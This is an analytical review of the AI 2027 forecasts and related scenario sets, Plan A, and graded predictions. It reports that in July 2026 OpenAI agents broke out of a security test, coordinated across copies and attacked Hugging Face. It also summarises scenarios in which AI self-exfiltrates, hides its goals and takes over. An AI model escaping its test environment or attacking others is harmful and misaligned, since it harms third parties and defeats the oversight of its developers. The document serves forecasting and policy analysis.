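The forecasts about hacking are easier to compare with events. *AI 2027* predicted that by early 2026 AI would match a top professional team on hacking tasks that take the team four hours. In the scenario, Agent-2 is judged capable in January 2027 of breaking into servers, copying itself and avoiding detection, though its developers don't know whether it would do so. By February it is only slightly worse than the best human hackers, and thousands of copies can work at once.

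Real AI systems caused serious trouble before then. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cyber-security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Binder, the US government had also become worried enough about hacking to put temporary export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

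The Hugging Face attack supports the scenario's claims about AI skill and coordination between copies. It is weaker evidence for AI with secret long-term plans, because METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. The fictional company was also more alert than OpenAI. In *AI 2027*, a monitoring system detects China's theft as it happens, whereas Hugging Face disclosed the real attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible.

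These incidents don't show who will have the advantage once defenders have equally good AI. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects it to be the defenders. He argues that developers will use AI to find their own bugs before releasing code. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would do great damage, but would lose that advantage once everyone had one. Buterin admits he is more optimistic than most experts in the field, and part of his evidence is a chart of falling bug rates based on a survey by an AI chatbot.

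Kokotajlo and colleagues partly agree with him. In their slowdown ending, heavily protected American and Chinese projects reach a deadlock in which neither can do decisive damage, and the authors cite a theory paper that they read as predicting that defenders will eventually have the advantage. But the American lead in AI then starts to shift the balance again. The disagreement is therefore less about software than about whether one side gets far enough ahead to make the other's defences useless.

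### Engineered pathogens and rapid cures

*AI 2027* makes two different claims about biological weapons. The first is that AI could help amateurs design them, which outside testers find a cheap version of Agent-3 alarmingly good at in July 2027, after retraining it on public data. The second is that a superintelligence could wipe out humanity with biological weapons of its own, as it does in the race ending.

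The research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in mid-2025 that bears on the first claim. The trial gave 153 novices internet access, either alone or with AI models, and had them attempt laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. Models from 2025 therefore didn't turn novices into competent virologists. The trial can't show what a model from 2027 would do, and it has almost no bearing on a superintelligence that directs its own laboratories.

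Buterin, who funds work on pandemic prevention but isn't a biologist, has made the best-known argument against the second claim. He mainly objects that *AI 2027* lets the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences stay about where they are, which seems inconsistent in a world that has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He writes that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install some sensors, lamps and filters.

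Buterin estimates that such measures could reduce the spread of airborne diseases 10 to 20 times. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate testing and quarantine by 3, and stronger immune systems by 1.5, which multiply to 18. He says that would be enough to stop even measles. One person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold reduction would bring the number to 1 or below, while a tenfold reduction would leave it above 1. The factor of 3 also requires tests that recognise a new pathogen before anyone falls ill, and the scenario's pathogens spread quietly to avoid such early detection. To detect them, Buterin relies on sensors that could pick up unfamiliar genetic sequences in the environment.

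His figures are guesses that a specialist should check, but he doesn't need them all to be right, because he thinks a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. He also concedes that a biological war with AI would be extremely dangerous, and that his argument doesn't cover some of the weapons in the scenario, such as mosquito-sized drones.

Buterin says these defences work only if local authorities are not puppets of the hostile AI, and if the AI can neither hack everyone's defences nor persuade people to stop defending themselves. In *AI 2027*, the AI has captured governments and the media before it attacks, and the strongest Chinese and American AIs have merged, so there is no loyal second-strongest AI to install the filters. His response is therefore more convincing as an objection to that earlier concentration of power than as an account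 of what people could do in 2030 if it had already happened.

The same scenario has cures for most diseases by the end of 2029. Much of the work of developing a cure is testing rather than thinking, as the Covid vaccines showed. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December, after a trial with 30,000 people. Even that was exceptionally fast. Trials of treatments for cancer and ageing can take much longer because researchers have to wait to see whether the treatments extend patients' lives.

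Better AI could shorten this by choosing drugs that are more likely to work and by finding early signs that they work. Dario Amodei, who trained as a biophysicist and runs Anthropic, has argued that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He has a commercial interest in optimism, but his estimate is slower than the one in *AI 2027*, which allows two years between superintelligence and cures for most diseases. Kokotajlo and colleagues briefly acknowledge the problem when they describe new medicines moving through the US regulator at a speed that is "unprecedented (but still excruciatingly slow)".

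### Which claims depend on superintelligence

Specialists can already test the parts of *AI 2027* that come before superintelligence. They can judge, without an opinion on takeoff, whether China is pooling its chips, how easily a spy could copy a model, and how much AI helps a novice in a laboratory. These claims also affect the later story. For instance, without a merged Chinese project close behind, OpenBrain's committee has much less reason to keep using an AI under suspicion.

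The cures, the fivefold faster factory conversion and the final attack all depend on superintelligence, and knowledge of vaccines or machine tools won't make them happen by 2030 without it. If superintelligence does arrive, specialists can no longer say with confidence what is impossible, but they can still identify steps that take time however clever the planner is, such as observing patients and building power stations. Adding two or three years for these steps wouldn't make a misaligned superintelligence safe, but it would give people longer to notice what it was doing.

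Unlike those claims, the forecasts of very fast economic growth don't depend on superintelligence. Binder's doubling economy and the 85% in *AI 2040* require only AI and robots that can do almost all the work. The economists in the survey considered something close to that and still expected growth of about 3.5%, so *AI 2027* can't dismiss them as people who haven't taken advanced AI seriously. But the survey didn't specify how many robots there would be or how quickly factories could build more. Asking the economists to forecast growth given those numbers would show whether they doubt that the robots would be built or that the robots would add much to growth.

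## Scenario sets for officials and scenarios that recommend a plan

Officials have to make decisions before anyone knows whether the economists or the AI forecasters are right about growth. Some writers describe several contrasting futures so that officials can check a policy against each one. Others describe a single future in which governments follow the writers' preferred plan. Neither approach gives a best guess about what will happen, as *AI 2027* does.

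### Building a set of futures

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five futures for policymakers. It comes from the Centre for Future Generations, the European think tank that exchanged feedback with the AI Futures Project. The team used morphological analysis, a technique in which planners choose the most important uncertain factors, list the states each could take, write out every combination and discard those that don't make sense.

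The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and kept nine that were reasonably independent. It dropped a Chinese move against Taiwan, for example, because that would matter mainly through its effects on chip supplies and rivalry. It also dropped job losses, because they would mostly follow from automation. Each of the nine is a yes-or-no question with a definition. For example, AI research counts as automated if AI agents could make the whole process at least three times faster. The nine questions give 512 (2^9) combinations.

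A grid of three of the factors shows how the technique works.

| AI automates AI research | US–China race | Binding global agreement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Keep |
| No | No | Yes | Keep |
| No | Yes | No | Discard: too little at stake for a race |
| No | Yes | Yes | Discard: too little at stake for a race |
| Yes | No | No | Keep |
| Yes | No | Yes | Keep |
| Yes | Yes | No | Keep |
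| Yes | Yes | Yes | Discard: the race would break the agreement |

The rule about there being too little at stake comes from the Centre, and the rule in the last row is an added illustration. Both are debatable. Governments might race because they expect AI to automate research, even if it never does. In *AI 2027*, China's leaders commit to the race when AI is making OpenBrain's algorithmic progress only 50% faster.

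The Centre's four published rules would cut the 512 combinations to 210. The team then grouped similar futures and chose about ten that it thought policymakers most needed to see, so its judgement narrowed the set by a much larger proportion than the rules did.

Two of the rules also don't fit the definitions. One is meant to keep futures in which people misuse powerful open-weight models, but as written it removes those with weak guardrails, where misuse is most likely. This is probably a slip in the write-up, since one of the finished stories is about that kind of misuse. The other slip could matter more, because it removes futures in which China is far ahead. The rule excludes futures with both a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead over China, unless there is a global agreement. Under the Centre's definitions, a Chinese developer a year ahead of everyone else would meet both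 conditions.

The Centre left out some futures it considered plausible. For instance, powerful open-weight models might cause no large-scale harm, but the team thought officials would learn more from a story in which they did. The number of bad outcomes in the set therefore does not show how likely they are.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* sorts its five finished stories by whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. In "Plateau", AI runs short of good training data and settles into narrower uses. In "Big AI", a few companies control capable agents that still need human oversight. The others are "Diplomacy", "Arms Race" and "Takeoff". Each story has two endings.

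Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts, mostly between September and November 2024. The Centre invited people from universities, civil society and government and excluded anyone with direct ties to industry. It also asked specialists about their own subjects, such as biological weapons or Chinese AI, which *AI 2027* seems not to have done. In "Arms Race", the team had assumed that a state-backed race would lead to open conflict, but some reviewers expected a long standoff, so the story now has an ending for each.

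### Official sets

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, also has five futures. For the original set, in 2023, the Office combined five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, into 32 scenarios. It removed the incoherent ones, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, so the votes don't show which future they expected. More than 70 experts took part in the project.

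The Office rewrote all the stories for the new edition, with help from the AI Security Institute, and treated job losses separately from how widely people use AI. It added a more hopeful future, "Augmented Growth", to balance the risks. In "Take-Off", the most extreme scenario, AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task from 2029. The leading system hides its goals while the United States and China race, and a leaked memo suggests that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server. This is close to the plot of *AI 2027*, but economic growth reaches only the level of the post-war boom.

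*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covers AI's abilities and leaves out most of the politics. It describes four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress continues, in 2030 AI can do many professional tasks that take a person a month. The accelerating scenario assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. The *AI 2027* timelines supplement made the same assumption and drew a lot of criticism for it. The assumption is easier to defend as one of four scenarios, because Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues don't claim that it is right.

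They interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and then asked the OECD's own expert group to review the result. The interviews covered what the specialists expected the best AI systems of 2030 to do and to still get wrong. Their expectations mostly matched the two middle scenarios, though all of them thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible.

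The three sets aren't independent of each other or of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland both commented on the Centre's drafts, as did Hobbs and Docherty, who later wrote the OECD paper. The AI Security Institute worked on the British set, and one of its staff was among the OECD's nine interviewees. All three sets include a fast takeoff, but because of these overlaps, their agreement is only weak evidence for one.

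### Testing a policy without probabilities

Officials can use a scenario set to find out where a policy stops working. The next table applies four of the British futures to a programme that retrains office workers who lose their jobs to AI.

| Future | What happens to workers | What retraining could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI mainly replaces junior staff doing routine work | Help a fairly small group |
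| Augmented Growth | Some people lose jobs, but many new ones appear | Prepare people for the new jobs |
| Transformation Economy | Many people lose office jobs and later move into care, hospitality or construction for less pay | Ease the move, but not restore their incomes |
| Take-Off | Only half of those displaced find new work | Leave many people without a job |

An official might conclude that the programme is worth having but needs a plan for supporting people's incomes alongside it. An official who read only one of the four futures could have missed this. The Office also suggests working backwards from a future the government wants to the steps that would lead there, and adding sudden shocks to see which plans still work. It left new British policies out of the scenarios so that officials could test their own.

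But an official can't work out from a set of scenarios how much to spend. Suppose preparing for "Take-Off" would cost £1 billion, prevent £20 billion of losses if it happened, and achieve nothing otherwise. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of "Take-Off" is above 5%. None of the three sets indicates whether it is. Hobbs and colleagues think the evidence is too uncertain for probabilities, and the Centre wanted readers to take each future seriously rather than ask which was most likely. Both reasons are understandable, but an official with a limited budget still has to guess the probabilities, and may treat five futures as equally likely.

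The scenarios are also hard to score without probabilities. In "Plateau", by the Centre for Future Generations, progress has largely levelled off by late 2026. AI kept improving instead, but this doesn't count against the Centre's accuracy, because it never said how likely "Plateau" was. The OECD's scenarios range from AI stuck at about its 2025 level to a variant with superintelligence, so almost any outcome will fall within them. The Centre does give yearly figures for computing power and scores on RE-Bench, the test of AI research skills, but it describes the scores as illustrations, not predictions. Elsewhere, it recommends that governments pair scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections, which would supply much of what its own scenarios lack.

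### Making a policy's supporters write the story

Scenario scrutiny, as the AI Futures Project calls it, requires people who propose a policy to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. If they can't, the policy probably has a flaw. The group distinguishes this from scenario planning, which explores many possible futures, because scenario scrutiny aims to find the weak points in one plan.

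Retraining is one of its examples. The policy becomes harder to defend when someone tries to write what happens after AI can do all office work, though it sounds sensible because workers displaced by earlier waves of automation eventually found new kinds of work. People might move into manual jobs, but the writer then has to say how many such jobs there are and how long AI researchers take to automate those too. The British set reaches a milder conclusion about retraining because AI can do all office work in only some of its futures.

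A story can also show that nobody has thought a goal through. Many American proposals aim to beat China to AGI. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom the group quotes, asks what the United States would do next if it won by a year. It could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China access or just enjoy the extra growth until China caught up, and each choice would lead to a very different world.

Making AI companies legally liable for harm fails in another way. In the autumn of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain suspects that Agent-4 is misaligned, but DeepCent is only two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit doesn't help OpenBrain's committee much in deciding what to do. The group accepts that liability might still prevent other harms, such as criminal misuse. To test a modest policy like this, the group suggests writing a story in which the policy matters and then asking how contrived the events had to be.

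The group considers passing the test a minimum requirement, like submitting a blueprint before winning a building contract. But physics limits what a builder can propose, while a scenario writer decides how the other characters behave. The group wants those characters to follow their incentives, as players do in its tabletop exercise, but one reader replied that national leaders often act out of pride or on a whim.

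### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project published its own recommended scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. In its announcement, the group describes the scenario as what should happen, and as plausible enough to aim for. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but isn't listed as an author, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices, while every other country follows its interests and cheats when cheating benefits it.

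In the late 2020s, a series of alarming AI incidents convinces the US president that events are out of control. The president proposes joint regulation, and China accepts because it shares some of these fears and is losing the race. Neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They trace existing chips through sales records and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect.

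In their notes on the Kokotajlo interview, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre. Some of the technology doesn't exist yet, and Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to develop.

Kokotajlo bases the plan on four principles:

- Governments buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion.
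- Companies publish how they train their AIs, though conversations with customers stay private.
- AI spreads widely enough that no company or country has a monopoly.
- Governments can undo the build-up of computing power. If the deal collapses, they destroy the data centres built under it, because a race that restarted with 10 or 100 times as many chips would be even faster.

From the early 2030s, both countries jointly raise a limit on AI's abilities. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, once AIs match the best human experts. They keep these AIs in guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend. Around 2040, once they are confident they have solved alignment, they give AIs final control over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while people continue to run everyday policy. An intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards.

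The writers don't want a much longer delay, because they expect the deal to break down eventually. Alexander cites New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026. Someone might also hide chips. The writers estimate that inspectors would find about 98.5% of them, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

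One reader asked why a secret project would take so long to reach superintelligence, when an open race would have reached it about a year after the pause began. The project would be enormously slower with only one in 67 of its country's chips. But as the reader pointed out, it could copy nearly all the research other companies publish. The length of the safe period therefore depends on how far better algorithms can replace computing power.

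Another reader worried that someone would publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce dangerous AI on ordinary hardware. A defender answered that the plan tries to slow such research, partly by making it impossible to profit from secret discoveries, and that most algorithmic advances need large amounts of computing power anyway. If they don't, inspecting the big data centres won't be enough. Publication also fits badly with the principle of reversibility, because governments can't withdraw a published idea the way they can destroy a data centre.

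The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even then there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which leaves a roughly 4–17% chance that the world both adopts the plan and survives it. Readers can see from these estimates how likely the authors think their own scenario is, which they can't do with the official sets. But the forecast will be hard to score unless someone first decides what counts as "something like" Plan A.

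### Objections from a paid critic

The AI Futures Project had employed a part-time consultant for about a year, mainly to criticise drafts of *AI 2040*. It acted on some of the comments and asked the consultant to publish the rest alongside the scenario. Nobody at the project reviewed this critique first. The consultant warned readers that someone on the project's payroll isn't a fully unbiased judge. Still, a detailed account of an insider's disagreements on the day of publication was more than *AI 2027* had offered. The critique covers the overall framing but doesn't check the models behind the economics or the hidden chips.

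The consultant's first complaint is that *AI 2040* is an optimistic forecast, somewhere between a prediction and a recommendation, so readers can't tell which events the authors want, which they merely accept and which they included for realism. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038 and AIs take over final control two years later. The authors might consider this timeline ideal, or they might think nothing slower is politically possible. The consultant finds it far too fast for ordinary people to understand and consent to. He or she had advised the authors to remove every date after the deal, but they put one in the title.

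Alexander is enthusiastic about the plan, but his post supports this objection. He says that the intelligence explosion comes soon after the handover "just for narrative flow", and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs need that long to be sure it is safe. Rodriguez and Cox report that the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Someone who knows only the title and the plot would get these important parts of the recommendation wrong, although supplements explain some of the reasoning.

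The consultant also thinks the authors pay too much attention to the race between the US and China and too little to politics within each country. AI is likely to seriously disrupt both countries well before superintelligence. American parties already fear what their opponents could do with it, and China's leaders care a great deal about stability, so both governments may become cautious without a treaty. Describing a race as the natural course of events could help cause one. A treaty would also be more durable if it grew out of domestic laws, whereas leaders could use one imposed from above to strengthen their own power.

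A reader of the announcement objects that the scenario doesn't explore whether an American government might take over AI companies if voters come to fear them. Both critics doubt that a president would go straight from alarm to a deal with Beijing. Kokotajlo has since moved towards the consultant's position. In the interview, recorded a few weeks after publication, he says that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He adds that this would slow China too, because its progress depends heavily on American research.

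He was much less receptive to the third objection, that the authors accept the idea of a sharp takeoff too uncritically. The consultant argues that AI's test scores have risen far faster than its effects on the world, and that anyone who expects a sudden leap in power should explain why this gap will close. The gap might exist because AI relies more on memorised material than its scores suggest, or because weak links in the economy hold it back. The consultant's preferred explanation is that clever individuals don't automatically produce cumulative progress, as psychology's trouble with unreliable findings shows. On this view, controlling AI in 10 to 20 years might matter about as much as controlling the American or Chinese military does today.

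Kokotajlo replied that he sympathised with the criticisms in general but not with the word "uncritically". He has made public predictions about AI's effects since 2021 and considers them fairly accurate overall. He had overestimated AI propaganda, but underestimated AI companies' revenue and AI's contribution to economic growth. He also argued that companies' use of AI to speed up their own research is a real-world effect, and probably the most important one.

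This is a good defence against the charge of not having thought about it, but weaker support for the takeoff itself. His record comes from years when people still did most AI research, and the disagreement is about what happens when they no longer do. Alexander concedes that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong and the plan hardly matters. The consultant expects something in between, with AI becoming enormously powerful over a decade or two. Governments would then still need rules for it, but would have more time to try them at home before negotiating with a rival.

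## How the forecasts have scored so far

Kokotajlo often cites his record when people doubt his forecasts. That record starts with his 2021 essay, *What 2026 looks like*. Jonny Spicer picked out 35 of the essay's predictions for 2022 to 2024 and graded them in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025).

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
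| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(Spicer's printed totals for the last two columns, 8 and 6, don't match his rows.) The share he judged right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year of the story builds on the last.

Spicer had no part in writing the essay, but he spent only about an hour grading its predictions and relied mostly on intuition. He changed several scores after hearing from Lifland, who hadn't checked them all. He also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Every prediction he marked as wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, so Kokotajlo's clear mistakes were in predictions that went beyond what experts already expected.

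Three of the predictions that most impressed Spicer were that by 2023 AI companies would earn back their training costs within about a year, that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 calculations, and that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. When Clara Collier went through the essay with Kokotajlo for Asterisk, she counted the third as a miss because companies did train some bigger models that year, and he didn't object. Both verdicts are defensible because the essay never defined "substantially".

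Kokotajlo was right that groups of AI agents would check each other's work and that AI assistants would become popular around 2026. He also predicted American limits on chip exports, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022. He was wrong that new factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024. Spicer found that only three of the seven chip factories opened since 2022 could make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Kokotajlo also expected companies to create agents by training language models on games such as *Diplomacy*, but they mostly used mathematics, coding and web research.

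His biggest miss was AI persuasion. In the essay, AI-written propaganda grows so much from 2024 to 2026 that liberals and conservatives end up using separate versions of the internet. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had basically got this wrong. He thinks the technology would allow it, so he mainly misjudged how eagerly governments, parties and companies would use it. But the prediction is hard to score. He also said that the true effect could be as large as he had predicted or close to zero, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

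Spicer's impression was that the technical predictions had held up better than the ones about society. If that pattern continues, the later parts of *AI 2027* are likely to hold up less well, because they depend heavily on how governments behave.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For the numerical predictions, they estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. A pace of 1 means that progress is on schedule, and a pace of 0.5 means that it is half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after the release, so the pace was roughly a third.

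| Measure | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
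| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | Rising through 2025 | Well behind |

Some results depend on which version of the prediction is scored. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original timelines model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. It was growing at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph that the team shared on publication, which contained an error. Readers had seen that graph, so they could fairly hold the team to the lower figure.

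The research speed-up is also hard to score because nobody measures it directly. The forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of that year was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario.

Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that reality was moving at about 65% of the story's pace. They grouped the predictions into categories, such as revenue and computing power, and averaged across the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the type of average. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The individual averages are higher mainly because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power. If those seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have averaged only 53%:

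(15 × 0.75 − 7 × 1) / 8 = 0.53

The authors preferred the category averages because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. That is a good reason, and the averages also gave the less flattering figure. But the 15 predictions are not independent tests. A company that buys more chips than expected could make several of them come true at once, and revenue and valuation tend to rise together.

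Dividing the time an event takes in the story by the pace gives the time it would take at that pace. In the story, superintelligence arrives about 33 months after April 2025. At 65% of the story's pace, it would take 33 / 0.65, or about 51 months, and arrive in mid-2029. The next table does the same for other paces. It puts the automation of coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, which matches the authors' own conversion.

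| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of average therefore moves the predicted date of superintelligence by a year and a half. The calculation also assumes the same pace throughout, although progress in the scenario speeds up in 2027 because AI takes over the research. When the authors allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, their model put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

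### Later scores and looser predictions

In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note raising the pace to about 75%, based on preliminary data. The following month, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They no longer counted the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included a large error on SWE-bench, or the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which were mostly accurate. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but it means the new figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 65%, and part of the rise may come from the change of method.

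The blog Second Thoughts objected that the original 65% mostly reflected measures like benchmark scores and data centre construction, which aren't directly related to what AI can do in the real world. The authors themselves estimated that the speed-up of AI research was only 17% of what they had predicted. One of them replied that revenue, which does reflect real use, had since overtaken the scenario's figures. Revenue is good evidence that customers value AI, but an intelligence explosion depends much more on the research speed-up, which was the weakest result.

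The largest error in the August grading was about public opinion, where the authors' chosen survey showed no increase in concern about AI. They wondered whether another measure would have been better, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before. A reader of the copy of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) on a discussion forum trusted the survey over their impression, because the authors mostly hear from people who already care about AI. One author agreed that outsiders should trust the survey more. He also suggested leaving public opinion out of the pace calculation, because greater awareness of AI doesn't make it improve faster. This is right for a forecast of AI's abilities, but it would be more convincing if the authors had decided it before the measure scored badly.

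The predictions without numbers are harder to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of those for 2025 to be on pace. As predicted, AI agents that could order food or shop online appeared but struggled to find many users, while coding agents became much more useful. Some of the correct predictions were easy to make. For example, the authors acknowledge that companies already had written rules for their models' behaviour when the scenario came out.

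The forecasters had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they put the actual lead at zero to two months. One reader complained that they hadn't named the leading company. The same reader would have given a B or B-minus to the prediction that companies would update their models "frequently", because the forecasters never defined the word and it could have meant every day.

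Another prediction was that AI in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote to the scenario had excluded behaviour that users encouraged, and users had partly encouraged Grok's, so the authors called the incident only a potential counterexample.

They were stricter about mid-2026. They counted the chapter "China Wakes Up" as more of a miss because China hadn't merged its AI companies or put AI first. They also doubted that the leading companies had reached the level of security in the story. But they considered the forecast that Chinese models would be about six months behind American ones basically right. One copy of the August update puts the actual gap at about seven months and another at four, but both give the same verdict.

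The scenario's numbers are therefore the better test, and the qualitative grades should count for less until someone outside the project has repeated them.

### How the authors' dates have moved

The authors have also revised their forecasts several times. The next table shows their median years for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every mental task. The figures up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The April figures were calculated by applying the shift of about a year and a half reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

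| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | New evidence | New model or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | | |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | AI tools slowed programmers in a trial | Corrections to the timelines model |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in the story | Early results from the AI Futures Model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | | The finished AI Futures Model |
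| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons, more use of coding agents | Kokotajlo's lower requirement for automated coding |

Before 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland had mostly moved their dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from around 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

The corrections of 2025 were largely about the model. Lifland's move from 2033 to 2035, for instance, came from the AI Futures Model and not from anything that had happened in AI. April 2026 was more of a response to events. METR's new measurements led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon that AI would need for automated coding from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone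 saves

4 × log₂(3) ≈ 6 months

His median forecast for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and roughly a third of that shift came from changing his mind about what the job requires.

In August the dates moved only slightly earlier, but the authors changed how they reached them. They added forecasts from AI companies' revenue and from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If U is the current uplift, D is the time that U − 1 takes to double, and full automation corresponds to an uplift of 20, the wait is

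time = D × log₂(19 / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo guessed an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, which together give 21 months, or about May 2028. An uplift of 4, which Anthropic's staff reported, would give 13 months. An uplift of 1.2, the upper figure from a METR study that probably underestimated the effect, would give 33 months.

Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates, and became slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three. The authors say they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing, but admit they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had the same evidence, yet his median for AGI was still years later than Kokotajlo's. When a reader pointed out that the two weren't converging, Lifland called this somewhat concerning.

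The authors also clarified in August that their dates assume AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Until then they hadn't agreed on whether to allow for governments slowing AI development. This assumption makes the forecasts easier to interpret but harder to score. If AGI arrives late after governments or companies have deliberately slowed it, people will disagree about how much of the miss was forecasting error.

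### The revision of November 2026

The latest revision is much larger. After METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. The update puts the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%.

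They calculated that AI's help alone was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. But the scenario's multipliers cover only progress in algorithms. If algorithms account for half of all progress, as the scenario assumes, they would have to be improving about 2.4 times as fast to produce the 1.7 figure. The scenario had them improving 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026.

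The measure that had scored worst in February was ahead of schedule by November, partly because the forecasters had replaced their own estimate of the speed-up with METR's. METR's estimate is more independent but still rough. If AI's share of the acceleration is the same across METR's whole range, AI's contribution could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.4.

The AI Futures Model had forecast this result poorly. Less than three months earlier, even with Kokotajlo's settings, it had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The authors considered several explanations without reaching a firm conclusion. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The original story had come closer on this point than the more careful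 model that replaced its supplements.

Zvi also takes short timelines seriously but did not go as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks much of the change was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting faster progress for months. If he is right, the November revision was as large as it was partly because the authors had been slow to respond to earlier evidence.

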